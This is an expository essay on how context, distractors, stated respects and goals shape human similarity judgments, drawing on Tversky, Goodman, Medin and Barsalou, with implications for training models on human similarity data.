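In studies of consumer choice, people are often more likely to choose a product when a slightly worse version of it is also on offer. Medin and colleagues expected distractors to have the same *attraction effect* in similarity judgments, and recognized that it would work against diagnosticity.

Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues (2022), in *Context effects in similarity judgments*, argue that this competition is why the diagnosticity effect has been so hard to replicate. In their first experiment, 210 people chose which of three spirals was most similar to a target spiral 7 cm across. Two of the options were equally far from the target in size, one smaller and one larger. Each step of distance was a 10% change in size, so at four steps these options measured about 4.8 and 10.2 cm. The third option, the distractor, was either always smaller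 than the target or always larger for a given person, and its distance varied from one step to eight.

Suppose the distractor is larger than the target. If it is much closer in size to the target than the 10.2 cm spiral is, most people choose the distractor. As it grows towards 10.2 cm, people choose the 4.8 cm spiral more often than the 10.2 cm one, which is the pattern Tversky found. Once the distractor reaches about 12.4 cm, it is clearly a worse match than the 10.2 cm spiral, and the attraction effect appears, with people choosing the 10.2 cm spiral more often than the 4.8 cm one.

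The second experiment used vertical lines and another 210 people. The same change from one effect to the other appeared when the distractor was longer than the target, but not when it was shorter. Participants also tended to prefer shorter lines, so the two fixed options were not as evenly matched as the design required.

Both experiments collected choices rather than rankings, so the part of the result that resembles diagnosticity could be substitution. A distractor of about 10 cm should split the votes of people who favour the larger spirals. Substitution cannot explain the attraction effect, because under substitution an added option can only take votes from the others.

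It is less clear that attraction changes similarity itself. Medin and colleagues discuss the possibility that people look for a reason to justify their choice, and being clearly better than the option next to it is an easy reason to find. In consumer studies by the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson, attraction was stronger when people expected to have to justify their choices. But Yearsley and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Choplin and Hummel that found attraction in similarity ratings as well as in choices.

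Yearsley and colleagues also proposed a model of how the two effects compete. It starts from an ordinary similarity for each pair. For spirals and lines, each other option *c* then changes the similarity of option *a* to the target *t* by

*s*(*a*, *c*) × [α*s*(*a*, *t*) − β*s*(*c*, *t*)]

where α and β are positive weights. These weights belong to this model and are unrelated to those in the contrast model. The idea is that *c* can either lead a person's thoughts towards the comparison of *a* with *t* or interrupt it. Let α and β both be 0.5, and let *a* have a similarity of 0.5 to the target and 0.8 to the distractor. If the distractor's own similarity to the target is 0.7, it lowers the similarity of *a* by 0.08. If it is only 0.3, it raises the similarity of *a* by 0.08. A distractor that has little in common with *a* hardly matters in either case.

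The model fitted both experiments better than a version with no context effects, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. So a fixed table could still supply the basic similarities, and a short rule could adjust them for the other options.

The theory doesn't fully explain the failed replications. Attraction could have cancelled diagnosticity in the rankings of countries, but only if the distractors were worse matches than their neighbours in roughly the right share of the sets, and the results with spirals don't show that they were.

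### Cycles in choices between two options

The clearest evidence that alternatives matter comes from a simpler task, in which people see a standard and only two options, so no third option can draw choices away from either one. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment with shapes *A*, *B* and *C* that differed from the standard in angle, size and colour. *B* was much closer to the standard than *A* in angle, but *A* was slightly closer in size and colour. The other two pairs had the same structure, but the large difference was in a different property for each pair.

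Someone who goes by the largest difference will choose *B* over *A*, *C* over *B*, and *A* over *C*. No fixed set of similarities to the standard can produce this cycle, because three numbers always have a consistent order. Each of 58 people made 144 choices. Without cycles, we would expect about half of each person's choices to follow the largest difference, and fewer than one person to follow it more than 90 times or fewer than 54. Instead, 20 people exceeded 90 and 4 fell below 54. *Similarity in Context* (Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt, 1997) also reports reliable cycles of this kind.

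Disagreement between judges cannot explain these results, because individual people made choices that fit no fixed order. But the researchers had adjusted the shapes for each person so that differences in angle, size and colour counted about equally, which makes cycles as likely as possible. The experiment shows that the other option can change which properties people weigh, but not how often this happens with ordinary objects.

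### What a softmax learns from pooled choices

Models trained on choices usually convert similarities into probabilities with a *softmax*, as in Muttenthaler and colleagues' formula for triplets. When people choose the option most similar to a target, the model gives each option a probability proportional to exp *s*, where *s* is its similarity to the target. The odds between options *b* and *c* are then exp(*s*_b − *s*_c), so a softmax with fixed similarities assumes that the other options never change these odds. Economists call this assumption the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

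The 100 judges in the earlier example break this assumption as a group. They choose the original frowning face over the original smiling one by 2 to 1 when the distractor smiles, and by 1 to 2 when it frowns. If researchers fit a softmax to each set separately, the difference between the two similarities is 0.69 in one set and −0.69 in the other. The distractor has only split one group of judges between two faces, but the fits make it look as though it has reversed which face is more similar.

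Fitting one fixed table to both sets does no better. Its best prediction for each original face is 37.5% in both sets, but the true figures are 50% and 25%. A model that takes the distractor as an input would fit the data well, but it would represent disagreement between the camps as a change in similarity. The accurate model gives each camp its own fixed similarities and averages the two camps' probabilities.

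Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, used photographs of food to test the assumption that other options don't change similarity. In one survey, 207 people answered questions written to produce a diagnosticity effect. For example, more people chose the kiwi when the distractor was a strawberry, and more chose the raspberry when it was a green pear. Another survey used random targets and options. Answers to both surveys violated the assumption to about the same degree. The other options moved an item's score by roughly a seventh of the typical spread between scores. The problem therefore also occurs with random sets, which make up most training data.

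Corrêa and colleagues attribute the deviations to context, because a further test found no sign of disagreement between judges after they removed one unusual person. That test measures how surprising each person's answers are, given everyone's answers, and compares the most surprising person with the least. It is suited to finding an odd individual but could miss a split into two equal groups, because over many questions the members of each would be about equally surprising. Substitution also predicts the kiwi and raspberry result. The surveys therefore show that a softmax with one fixed table is wrong for pooled choices, but not how much of the error comes from changed similarity.

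Work in economics suggests that disagreement between people could explain a lot. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) studied choices between two options at a time. In one snack experiment, 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's and 58% favoured M&M's over fruit snacks. If everyone shared one scale of preference, more than 84% should have favoured KitKat over fruit snacks, but only 61% did. This is easy to explain if some people prefer chocolate and others prefer fruit.

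Si worked out which patterns such divisions can produce. Shares of 90%, 90% and 60% for the same three comparisons, for instance, would rule out disagreement as the only cause. Si then applied the method to an existing experiment on image similarity and found that disagreement alone was a good explanation for the departures from a single scale. That experiment had no distractors, so it didn't test diagnosticity directly, but it shows that the confusion arises with similarity data as well as with snacks.

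The context in which people judge similarity can affect how well a model trained on their judgments performs. Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026), in *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, varied the context of a rating task for medical images and household objects, then trained vision models on the judgments. The models' performance differed widely between contexts. The source is a conference abstract that gives no figures and does not separate changes in similarity from other effects of the task, such as noisier answers.

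Researchers should therefore check whether individual judges change their rankings before making a model's similarities depend on the other options. They can ask for full rankings, or show the same person the same two options with different distractors. They should also record who gave each answer, so that a model can separate groups of judges who disagree. If differences between judges explain the shifts, each group can keep a fixed table of similarities. If the same people reverse their rankings, the model needs some rule for how the other options affect similarity, and that rule should have to predict new rankings better than a mixture of fixed tables does.

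How researchers store the answers also matters. For some data sets, they show people many options at once and then break each answer into triplets. If someone picks a kiwi from twelve fruits as the closest to a target, this produces eleven triplets, each recording the kiwi as closer to the target than one other fruit. Corrêa and colleagues warn against this practice because the person never made those eleven separate comparisons and might have answered some of them differently. Keeping the full list of options with each answer takes almost no extra effort, and without it nobody can later test whether the other fruits affected the choice.

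## Whether similarity means anything without a stated respect

In the experiments with faces and countries, nobody told people in what respect to compare them. Those comparing countries had to decide whether to go by politics, which makes Austria like Sweden, or by location, which makes it like Hungary. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that "*a* is similar to *b*" means almost nothing until someone specifies the respect.

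Goodman argued that similarity can't be defined by shared properties alone. If sharing one property is enough, everything is similar to everything else, and if two things must share all their properties, no two things are similar. Nor can we rank pairs by how many properties they share, because he argued that any two things share exactly as many properties as any other two.

### The ugly duckling theorem

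The proof treats a property as the set of things that have it, so "red" is the set of red things. Suppose the world contains only an apple, an orange and an android. These three objects form eight sets, including the empty set. Any two of the objects appear together in exactly two of these sets, the set of just those two and the set of all three. Each pair therefore shares two properties, and no pair is more similar than another.

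The same thing happens with *n* objects. A set that contains both *a* and *b* can include or exclude each of the other *n* − 2 objects, so there are 2^(*n* − 2) such sets. With 10 objects, every pair shares 256 properties. Another 2^(*n* − 2) sets contain *a* but not *b*, and as many contain *b* but not *a*. If salience in Tversky's contrast model were a simple count, the similarity of every pair would be (θ − α − β) × 2^(*n* − 2). This result is known as the *ugly duckling theorem*, after a 1969 proof by Satosi Watanabe, because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

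The argument depends on the premise that all properties count equally. Suppose instead that the set of fruits {apple, orange} has a weight of 3, the set of operating systems {apple, android} has a weight of 1, and all other sets have a weight of 0. Apple then has a similarity of 3 to orange and 1 to android. If we swap the two weights, apple is more similar to android than to orange. We can produce any table of similarities by giving each two-member set the number we want for that pair and every other set a weight of 0.

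Goodman considered the reply that only important properties should count, and objected that importance depends on context and on people's interests. People at an airport would disagree about which bags are alike, because a bystander may notice the luggage's shape and colour, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers care about where it is going and who owns it.

If anything, this is a reason to collect human similarity judgments rather than avoid them, since the objects alone can't determine the weights. Using the judgments as a fixed target is a problem only if people's weights change from one comparison to the next.

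### What a table loses without the respect

Goodman concluded that "is similar to" is little more than "a blank to be filled". He compared similarity to motion, which also makes no sense without a frame of reference. But stating the frame completes a claim about motion, whereas stating the respect makes the word "similar" unnecessary. For example, saying that two things are similar in being red just means that they are both red.

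Researchers sometimes test whether part of a neural network represents a recognisable concept by asking people to find the intruder in a list of words. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give the example of "apple", "orange" and "android". The intruder is "android" if the list is about fruit, but "orange" if it is about operating systems. Klindt and colleagues conclude that scores based on pairwise human similarity are insufficient, because the similarity of two items depends on the context.

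This is a thought experiment, and it relies partly on "apple" having two meanings. A photograph of an apple would remove most of the ambiguity. Goodman's luggage is a better example in this respect, because a suitcase is the same object to the pilot and to its owner.

Still, the triplet shows what can go wrong in training. If half the judges think of fruit and half think of operating systems, a model with one fixed table can at best give each answer a probability of 50%. The noise ceiling for this triplet would also be 50%, so the model would look perfect, although a model given the respect each judge had in mind could get nearly every answer right.

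Another of Goodman's examples shows that a table of pairwise similarities can lose information even when everyone agrees on the entries. In one set of three discs, one is red and blue, one is blue and yellow, and one is yellow and red. Each pair shares one colour, but no colour appears on all three. In a second set, the discs are red and blue, red and yellow, and red and green. Each pair again shares one colour, so a table that counts shared colours is the same for both sets, but all three discs in the second set are partly red. A model given only the table could not identify which set belongs to a single category.

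### How people supply the respects

In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) agreed with Goodman that similarity depends on the respects in which things are compared. But they argued that people can supply these respects without being told, and that comparing two things helps determine which ones they supply.

They also thought Goodman was wrong to treat a similarity claim as empty when it doesn't specify a respect. Someone who hears that quaggas are similar to zebras will probably guess that quaggas have hooves, and may be less sure about stripes. This is their intuition, and they had no data on it. A claim about one named property would support few such guesses. People may leave the respect open because they expect the two things to share properties that nobody has noticed yet. A list of respects also doesn't explain how the mind combines several properties into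 one judgment.

Their first experiment tested whether an item's properties depend on what it is compared with. They drew 17 figures, each with two incompatible interpretations. One looked like a comb with either three or four prongs, depending on whether the viewer saw the projection on the right as a prong or as part of the base. Each figure had two possible partners. For the comb, one partner clearly had three prongs and the other clearly had four. Each of the 24 students saw each figure beside only one of its partners, and typed what the two drawings had in common and how they differed.

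On average, 15.75 descriptions per figure agreed with the partner that the student saw, and 4.86 agreed with the partner that the student did not see. Students usually described the comb as having three prongs when it was beside a three-pronged partner and four when it was beside a four-pronged one. The pattern also held among the differences they listed (7.20 against 4.76), so a habit of listing similarities cannot fully explain it. For example, one listed difference was that one of the comb's four prongs was warped, which assumes that the comb has four.

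The pattern reversed for four other figures that were unambiguous. Students mostly mentioned features that the partner lacked (19.25 descriptions against 6.25). The partner affected what people noticed in both cases, but it made their interpretations of the two figures more alike only when a figure was ambiguous. The experiment measured descriptions rather than similarity, and Medin and colleagues accept that a more general effect of context could also explain the results.

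Something similar seems to happen with familiar things. When the researchers informally asked people to list properties of candy bars, nobody mentioned that you can buy them in a cinema. When people compared candy bars with popcorn, that was by far the most common answer. In the same work, 36 students rated pairs of words, mostly in pen, and crossed out 34 of their ratings, replacing 22 with a higher number and 12 with a lower one. This is weak evidence, but we would expect it if people keep finding shared properties as they compare.

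Medin and colleagues describe a study by Arthur Markman and Gentner that separates the effect of comparing from the effect of just looking. Participants saw pairs of pictures in which a woman receives something in one scene and gives something to a squirrel in the other. The experimenter pointed to the woman in the first scene and asked what went with her in the second. People who had first rated how similar the scenes were chose the squirrel, which also receives something, far more often than people who had not. Control groups showed that extra time with the pictures did not explain the difference.

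### Ratings that change beside another pair

In the third experiment in *Respects for Similarity*, 63 students directly rated the similarity of pairs of words from 1 to 9. They saw one pair at a time in half of the trials, and in the other half they saw three words at once and rated the top word against each of the other two. Eight of the 38 three-word sets contained a pair of opposites, such as black and white, and 30 contained a metaphorical pair, such as skin and bark. The third word always belonged to the same category as the top one.

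| Pair | Rated alone | Rated with the third word in view |
|---|---|---|
| black, white | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| black, red | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| sunrise, sunset | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| sunrise, sunbeam | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| skin, bark | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| skin, hair | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| average for opposites | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| average for their category partners | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| average for metaphorical pairs | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| average for their category partners | 5.0 | 5.8 |

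The proposed explanation for the opposites is that people who see black and white alone focus on the one dimension on which the two are as far apart as possible. When red is added, people notice that black and white are both colourless.

Split votes could explain the changes for Tversky's faces, but they can't here because these are ratings. A simple habit of using the whole scale can't explain them either, since it should have widened the gap between opposites and category partners instead of reversing it. But the order of the two pairs reversed in only 4 of the 38 sets, and that few reversals could be due to chance. The averages are therefore better evidence than the sunrise and sunset example. They suggest that the third word can move a rating by about a point but usually doesn't change the order of the pairs.

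Medin and colleagues also mention earlier work in which a shared property counted for more when the options already matched the standard in the same kind of way. For instance, if the options shared the standard's shapes, another match in shading counted for more than a match in how the parts were related. This may be because people find the question ambiguous and guess which kind of similarity the experimenter has in mind. If so, the similarity judgments researchers record partly reflect those guesses.

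### Why "more similar" is not "less different"

A fixed table of similarity judgments assumes that the more similar of two options is also the less different one. Tversky once found a correlation of −0.98 between judgments of similarity and difference. In 1990 Medin, Goldstone and Gentner asked people which of two options was more similar to a standard, or which was more different from it. The correlations were only −0.67 and −0.70 for two sets of figures, and people tended to pick the same option as both more similar and more different.

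In *Cognitive complexity explains processing asymmetry in judgments of similarity versus difference*, Ichien, Lin and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with 184 students. One question asked students to compare two word pairs with "bee : hive". "Plane : airport" has the same relation, since one thing is located in the other, while the words in "butterfly : wing" are closer in meaning to "bee" and "hive". Other questions used shapes. Students asked which option was more similar chose the one with the same relation 61% of the time. If difference were the opposite of similarity, students asked which option was more different should have chosen the same-relation option about 39% of the time, but they chose it 62% of the time.

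The simplest description is that people give relations more weight when they look for similarity. Ichien and colleagues write similarity as

(1 − α) × (similarity of features) + α × (similarity of relations)

and difference as the negative of the same sum, with its own α. Suppose that "plane : airport" scores 0.2 on features and 0.9 on relations, and "butterfly : wing" scores 0.8 and 0.3. With an α of 0.6, the totals are 0.62 and 0.50, so "plane : airport" is more similar to the standard. With an α of 0.4 they are 0.48 and 0.60, so it is also more different. When the researchers fitted α to each student's answers, it was reliably higher in the similarity group.

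They think this happens because relations take more effort to process than features, and difference takes more effort to judge than similarity. When the correct answer depended only on the relation, students were right 81% of the time when judging similarity and 69% when judging difference. There was no such gap when the answer depended on features.

In a second experiment, 129 students compared two short stories with a standard story. One had the same plot as the standard but different characters, and the other had similar characters in a different plot. When both options appeared at once, 61% of answers about similarity and 51% of answers about difference were based on the plot. When students had to read each story separately before comparing, the figures were 55% and 60%, a gap that could easily be chance. This fits the theory, but the statistical evidence is modest (*p* = 0.03 for the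 change between the two conditions). It also means that something as minor as the order in which items appear can change what people compare.

The odd-one-out task is the awkward case for alignment data because the person may have been looking for the most different item rather than the most similar pair. Ichien and colleagues always gave people a standard, so their results don't show how large this problem is with ordinary triplets. An easy test would be to ask some people for the odd one out and others for the most similar pair, using the same triplets.

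### Shared kind or shared scene

In *Bridging cultural and cognitive perspectives on similarity reasoning*, Carstensen, Saponaro and colleagues asked 70 adults in the United States and 88 in Italy to make 84 choices, such as whether a cow is more closely related to a chicken or to grass. The chicken is the same kind of thing as the cow, and the grass belongs to the same scene because cows eat it. Each person saw half of the items as pictures and half as words.

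In Italy, the odds of choosing the match from the same scene over the match of the same kind were about 40% lower with words than with pictures, although the 95% interval just touches no effect. In the American sample they were about 15% lower, and the interval easily includes no effect. The differences between groups of people were clearer. The odds of a scene match were more than 60% lower in the United States than in Italy, and about 70% higher in southern Italy than in the north.

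People agreed closely on which questions called for which type of answer, but individuals were much less consistent from one question to the next. This suggests that individuals have no general preference for kind or scene, and that their answers depend heavily on the particular items, as Medin and colleagues would expect.

Participants in this study chose which option was "most closely related", and grass could be closely related to a cow without being similar to it. Ichien and colleagues cite evidence that this distinction matters. People often rate things as more similar when they go together, such as a dog and a leash, but this effect disappeared in a 2019 study in which participants answered more questions and received reminders of the instructions. Some people may therefore judge association at first and switch to similarity only after more questions or reminders.

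### Similarity relative to a contrast class

All of these effects would be less surprising if similarity always involved more than the two things being compared. Poth (2023), in *Same but Different*, argues that it also involves a *contrast class*, the range of other things against which someone makes the comparison. The idea builds on work by the philosopher Corinne Bloch-Mullins, who notes that living costs in Seattle are similar to those in New York when compared against all the world's cities, but not against American cities alone. The contrast class can come from background knowledge, so there is still one when a judge sees only two items.

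The example alone is only a weak objection to a fixed table. With a single property, a narrower range makes every difference look larger, but the order of the pairs stays the same. With two properties, the order can change. Suppose one pair of cities differs by 20 points in cost and 2 degrees in temperature, and another pair by 5 points and 8 degrees. Across the world, costs span 100 points and temperatures span 25 degrees, so the differences as shares of each range add up to 0.28 for the first pair and 0.37 for the second. If American cities span 40 points and 20 degrees, the totals are 0.60 and about 0.53, so the second pair is now more similar.

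Poth also proposes how people might choose the weights that Goodman found missing. A rare shared feature should count for more than a common one because it is more informative, and people should expect features that vary widely to be more useful. Poth combines these preferences using Bayes' theorem. The theory describes how a sensible judge would behave, but Poth doesn't test it with new experiments or settle where the contrast class comes from. Still, it lets researchers partly answer "in what respect?" by recording or stating what the items are being compared against.

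### What researchers should record

Goodman was right that objects alone don't determine how similar they are, but a similarity question that doesn't specify a respect may still have an answer. Judges often agree fairly well, and their ratings can predict how they categorise things. Medin and colleagues note that a critic could reply that participants and experimenters share the same habits, and that this "hidden contract" makes similarity look more stable than it is. The reply seems correct as far as it goes. Shared habits are a good thing for a model to learn, but a data set that doesn't record the conditions under which people made their judgments doesn't show when those habits stop applying.

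Researchers should therefore record the list of options, the exact wording of the question, whether people saw words or pictures, and where the judges came from. They could also ask a smaller group about the same items with the respect stated, for instance "which two are most alike in what they are used for?" If the answers given without a stated respect closely match the answers about kind, the table measures similarity in kind, and a model trained on it should not be expected to predict which things people use together. If they match different respects for different items, one table can still predict them, but someone who wants to search by colour or use will need a model that takes the respect as an input.

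## Categories made up for a goal, such as things to save from a fire

Children, jewellery and photo albums have little in common, but most people would try to save all three from a burning house. Scott's *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability* (2003) adds money and pets as good examples of things to save, and gives chairs, televisions and pots as poor ones, although a person could rescue those about as easily. Goodman argued that a comparison needs to state the respect in which things are being compared. Nobody states one here, but the goal makes some properties matter far more than others.

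In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) used the term *ad hoc category* for a set of things that people group together to achieve a goal. Ordinary categories such as birds are based on properties that tend to occur together. An animal with feathers, for example, probably also flies and builds nests. Members of an ad hoc category need not share such properties. Things to save from a fire might include a dog and a stereo, although the dog has much more in common with wild mammals than with the stereo. People also seldom think of an ad hoc category until they need it. After someone has held several garage sales, "things to sell at a garage sale" becomes familiar and is no longer ad hoc. The term *goal-derived category* covers both the new and the familiar kind.

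If people judge a child and a necklace to be more similar when deciding what to save from a fire, no fixed target can be right for every purpose. But the fire might change only which things people pick, not how similar they judge them to be.

### Good and bad members

Some members of ordinary categories are better examples than others. A chair, for instance, is a more typical piece of furniture than a bookcase. The members of an ad hoc category, one made up for a goal, might all have been equally good examples, so Barsalou first tested this with 12 students. They read eight short stories, each followed by six items to rank from the best example of a category to the worst. In one story, a man in Las Vegas has double-crossed the Mafia and needs a way to avoid being killed. The options included moving to the mountains of South America and staying where he was living.

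The average agreement between two students' rankings was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was this high partly because every set included obvious non-members. Among the clear members alone it was 0.54, which still shows that people broadly agree on which members are better examples of the category.

Later experiments compared ad hoc categories, such as things that can float, with ordinary ones, such as fruit. Different groups of students judged how typical the members were, produced examples, memorised lists of members, and tried to work out a category from four of its members.

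| Measure | Ordinary categories | Ad hoc categories |
|---|---|---|
| agreement between two people's typicality ratings | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| agreement between two people's typicality rankings | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| different examples among the 80 that 20 people gave | 20.3 | 37.0 |
| examples written down in 15 seconds | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| words recalled from a list of members | 58% | 42% |
| ease of finding the category from four members (1–7) | 6.9 | 4.3 |
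| the same, after a story about the goal (1–7) | 6.8 | 6.3 |

People agreed about typical members equally well for ad hoc and ordinary categories, but they remembered ad hoc categories less well. In the recall experiment, students who had studied ad hoc categories remembered at least one word from an average of 7.33 of the 12 categories. The average was the same for students who had studied groups of unrelated words, and 9.42 for those who had studied ordinary categories. Once a student had remembered one member of an ad hoc category, the others were a little easier to recall than in the unrelated groups.

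Ad hoc categories may have more members, which would also make people's examples more varied. Barsalou's main reply is that each ordinary category had one or two examples that nearly everyone gave, and fewer that only slightly over half the group gave. Familiarity with a few favourite examples would produce that pattern, but random sampling from a smaller category would not.

The experiment on finding a category is the most relevant to similarity data. "Go to Mexico", "sail around the world", "become a drunk in Detroit" and "move to the remote reaches of Wyoming" are hard to connect without a story that mentions the Mafia. For a typical ad hoc set, the 12 students without a story came up with about six different categories, while the 12 who had read one came up with about two. Barsalou thought it useful that people don't see such categories all the time, because a chair that always brought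 emergency firewood to mind would be distracting. But people who supply similarity judgments usually have no goal in mind, so their answers will seldom reflect what the members of an ad hoc category share.

### Ideals instead of averages

The best examples of an ordinary category are usually the members most like the others. A robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is because it has more in common with the average bird. Similarity poorly explains what makes a good example of things to save from a fire, since a photo album and a pet have little in common.

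According to Scott's summary, Barsalou compared four possible predictors in 1985 of how typical a member of a category seems. These were *central tendency* (how similar the member is to the rest of the category), closeness to an *ideal* (such as having no calories, for things to eat on a diet), how often people thought the thing occurred as a member of the category, and how familiar they were with it. Central tendency was the best predictor for ordinary categories. For goal-derived categories, closeness to the ideal and frequency as a member were much better predictors. Celery can therefore be an excellent diet food without resembling other diet foods.

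In another experiment, Barsalou kept the items the same and changed only the category names. People studied descriptions of how often imaginary individuals jogged, read the newspaper, danced and so on. One group learned that the individuals were physical education teachers and current events teachers, and based their typicality ratings on jogging or newspaper reading. The other group learned that the same individuals were "Q programmers" and "Z programmers", and their ratings followed overall resemblance.

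Scott objects that the first group already had ideas about teachers and would have seen few of the other activities as relevant, while the second group was learning meaningless categories from scratch. This is a good objection to the claim that a single concept changed its structure, but the experiment still shows that a name can change which of the same individuals seem most typical.

### Why a new category need not change similarity

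None of these results proves that a goal changes similarity, as a toy example can show. Each thing has two scores, for how alive it is and how hard it is to replace: child (5, 5), photo album (0, 5), jewellery (0, 4) and pot (0, 1). By straight-line distance, jewellery is 3 from the pot and about 5.1 from the child, so it is more like the pot.

A person deciding what to save can look only at the second number, which is 5 for the child and the album, 4 for the jewellery and 1 for the pot. This gives a category with good and bad members, and an ideal, without changing any item's position. The fixed distances are still correct answers to "how alike are these?"

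Alternatively, the fire might make the person ignore the first number when judging similarity itself. Jewellery would then be at a distance of 1 from the child and still 3 from the pot, which reverses the order. Both accounts predict the same choice of what to carry out of the house, so we can't tell them apart from typicality ratings or choices of members.

In Barsalou's own explanation of typicality, people compare each item with a concept of the category. The concept for an ad hoc category contains only the properties that matter to the goal, so all other properties have zero weight in the comparison. The comparison is between a cake and the idea of something to avoid on a diet, not between the cake and a sausage, so the explanation doesn't require similarities between items to change. To find out whether a goal changes those similarities, researchers have to ask people how similar pairs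 of items are, with and without the goal.

### Snakes, raccoons and basketballs

Barsalou had done this in 1982, in a study of how context affects which properties come to mind. *Context-independent* properties come to mind whenever people think of a thing, while *context-dependent* ones come to mind only when the situation makes them relevant. For example, the word "basketball" may always bring "round" to mind, but "floats" only when there is water nearby.

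Combined with Tversky's contrast model, which Barsalou adopted, this explains how a goal could alter similarity. If thinking about pets brings to mind that a snake and a raccoon can both live in a house, the two animals gain a shared feature and become more similar. A feature that only the raccoon gains, such as being pleasant to stroke, would make them less similar. Context-independent properties would still count in both cases, so the model doesn't imply that similarity can take any value.

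In the experiment, people rated the similarity of pairs of things, either with a category name or without one. Anthony (2004) reports in *The Role of Situational Information in Conceptual Knowledge* that seeing the category's name raised the ratings for pairs from ad hoc categories but not for pairs from ordinary categories. Medin and colleagues describe the snake and the raccoon as much less similar with no context than as pets. This is a stronger claim than Barsalou's own report makes, and the main evidence is the average rating for the ad hoc pairs, not this one example.

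This is better evidence than the typicality results because people rated similarity directly. The difference between the two kinds of pair also counts against the idea that any added label raises ratings. An apple and an orange probably remind people of fruit anyway, so the word "fruit" adds little.

The effect depends on how people make the judgment. Anthony, Vallee-Tourangeau and Austin (1998), in *Perceived Similarity Between Paired Items*, repeated the experiment and asked some participants to write down the thoughts behind their ratings. Across all participants, naming the category again affected ad hoc pairs differently from ordinary ones. But it did not raise ratings of ad hoc pairs among people who wrote explanations, at least partly because they gave higher ratings even without the name. Anthony's later thesis, which appears to analyse the same experiment more fully, found the increase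 only when people wrote no explanations and the items were fairly typical of the category.

Anthony and colleagues suggest that people given no context look for one themselves. Someone comparing money with a wallet may think of pockets without prompting, and is more likely to do so when writing down reasons. If so, the ratings without a label measure similarity in whatever context each person thought of. The experiment couldn't separate the effect of explaining a rating from the effect of spending more time on it.

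The ratings may also partly reflect association, as they can with a dog and a leash. Anthony found that people often mentioned situations in which both things occur, and that the strength of the things' association with an event predicted their similarity ratings. A category name might therefore raise a rating just by reminding people that two things go together. The cause may not matter for a model that has to predict the ratings, but it matters a great deal if the model treats them as a measure of shared properties.

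A higher average for ad hoc pairs also doesn't show whether the order of the pairs changed, or how common such reversals are. If "pets" added the same amount to every pair of possible pets, a fixed table with one extra number for that category could predict the ratings. A clear reversal would be harder to predict this way. For example, people might find a snake more like a raccoon than like a rope when choosing a pet, but more like the rope when frightened by something on a dark path.

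### How far people agree about typical members

Barsalou argued in 1987 that even ordinary categories are less stable than they seem. In 20 groups of people who rated how typical things were of a category, the average correlation between two people in the same group ranged from 0.30 to 0.60. Eleanor Rosch had reported much higher agreement, but she compared group averages rather than individuals' ratings.

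Averages agree more closely than individuals because much of the disagreement cancels out. If two people's ratings correlate at *r* on average, the expected correlation between the averages of two groups of *n* people is

*nr* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

If the ratings of two individuals correlate at *r* = 0.45 on average, the expected correlation between the average ratings of two groups is 0.89 for groups of 10 and 0.94 for groups of 20. A table of average similarity judgments can be just as repeatable and still predict any one person's judgments rather badly.

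People agreed better with their own earlier ratings. Scott gives a correlation of about 0.80 for delays of up to a month, and a higher one after an hour. A blog summary of Barsalou's chapter, *Barsalou* (2012), gives 0.92 after an hour, 0.87 after a day and about 0.80 after a week or more.

One person's ratings on two occasions correlate at about 0.80. If everyone had the same opinions and differed only in how consistently they used the scale, two people's ratings should correlate at about the same level. They correlate at 0.30 to 0.60, so there must be lasting differences between people. Dividing these figures by 0.80 gives a rough estimate of 0.38 to 0.75 for the correlation between their underlying opinions.

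Barsalou concluded that stable concepts are an "analytic fiction" and that people build a concept each time they need it. Casasanto and Lupyan (2011), in *Ad hoc cognition*, suggest that all concepts and word meanings might be ad hoc. Scott thinks the evidence is much weaker than these claims require. People mostly changed their own ratings for moderately typical items, where a scale from 1 to 7 leaves the most room for change, and they were more consistent when they ranked the items. They were also more consistent in rating typicality than in other tasks. When people listed the properties of things twice, a week apart, their lists overlapped by only about 0.50.

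Scott also doubts the evidence from context. In one study, people judged coffee and tea to be much more typical beverages after reading about secretaries on a morning break. American students judged robins to be typical birds from an American point of view, but swans and peacocks from a Chinese one. Scott argues that they were judging a different category each time, such as drinks that secretaries have in the morning, while their concept of a beverage stayed the same.

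That seems at least as plausible as a changing concept, and it fits the toy example, in which the positions stay fixed but a new question changes which items are selected. A correlation of 0.80 after a month is also hard to reconcile with the strongest claims that concepts are unstable, unless people rebuild their concepts from much the same knowledge each time. If they do, the dispute is about how memory works and matters little to whether a model can learn the judgments.

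### Predicting a category that someone invents today

A fixed table of similarity judgments is most useful when a new category matches a familiar kind. If someone starts a collection of songbirds and shows a model a robin, the items rated most similar to the robin are a good guess at what else belongs. If the category is things to save from a fire and the only example is a photo album, the same method would probably rank a cookbook above a child, because a cookbook is more like a photo album.

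More examples may help, because a model given several things to save and several to leave behind can look for a property that separates them, even if its similarities never change. This only works if the embedding still represents that property. People would probably rate a full photo album and an empty one of the same design as nearly identical, but only the full one is worth saving. A model trained to give the two albums the same embedding would lose the information that distinguishes them. This is a reason to keep much of a network's original structure when fitting it to similarity judgments, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did with their penalties.

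Naming the goal can supply what the examples leave out, if the model knows which properties serve the goal. A table of similarities doesn't contain that knowledge. Its entry for a child and a necklace is the same whether the house is on fire or the owner is packing for a holiday and might take the child but leave the necklace in a safe.

To find out whether each goal needs its own similarity table, researchers should ask the same people to rate the same pairs under at least two goals and with no goal stated, including pairs whose order they expect to reverse. If the ratings rise but the pairs stay in the same order, a fixed table with a small adjustment is enough. If the goal changes only which items belong to the category, researchers can leave the similarities alone and train a separate component to score each item against the goal. It may be worth collecting separate judgments for goals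 that come up often, such as packing a suitcase. For a goal that nobody has had before, there are no judgments to collect in advance, so the model has to work from a description or a few examples.

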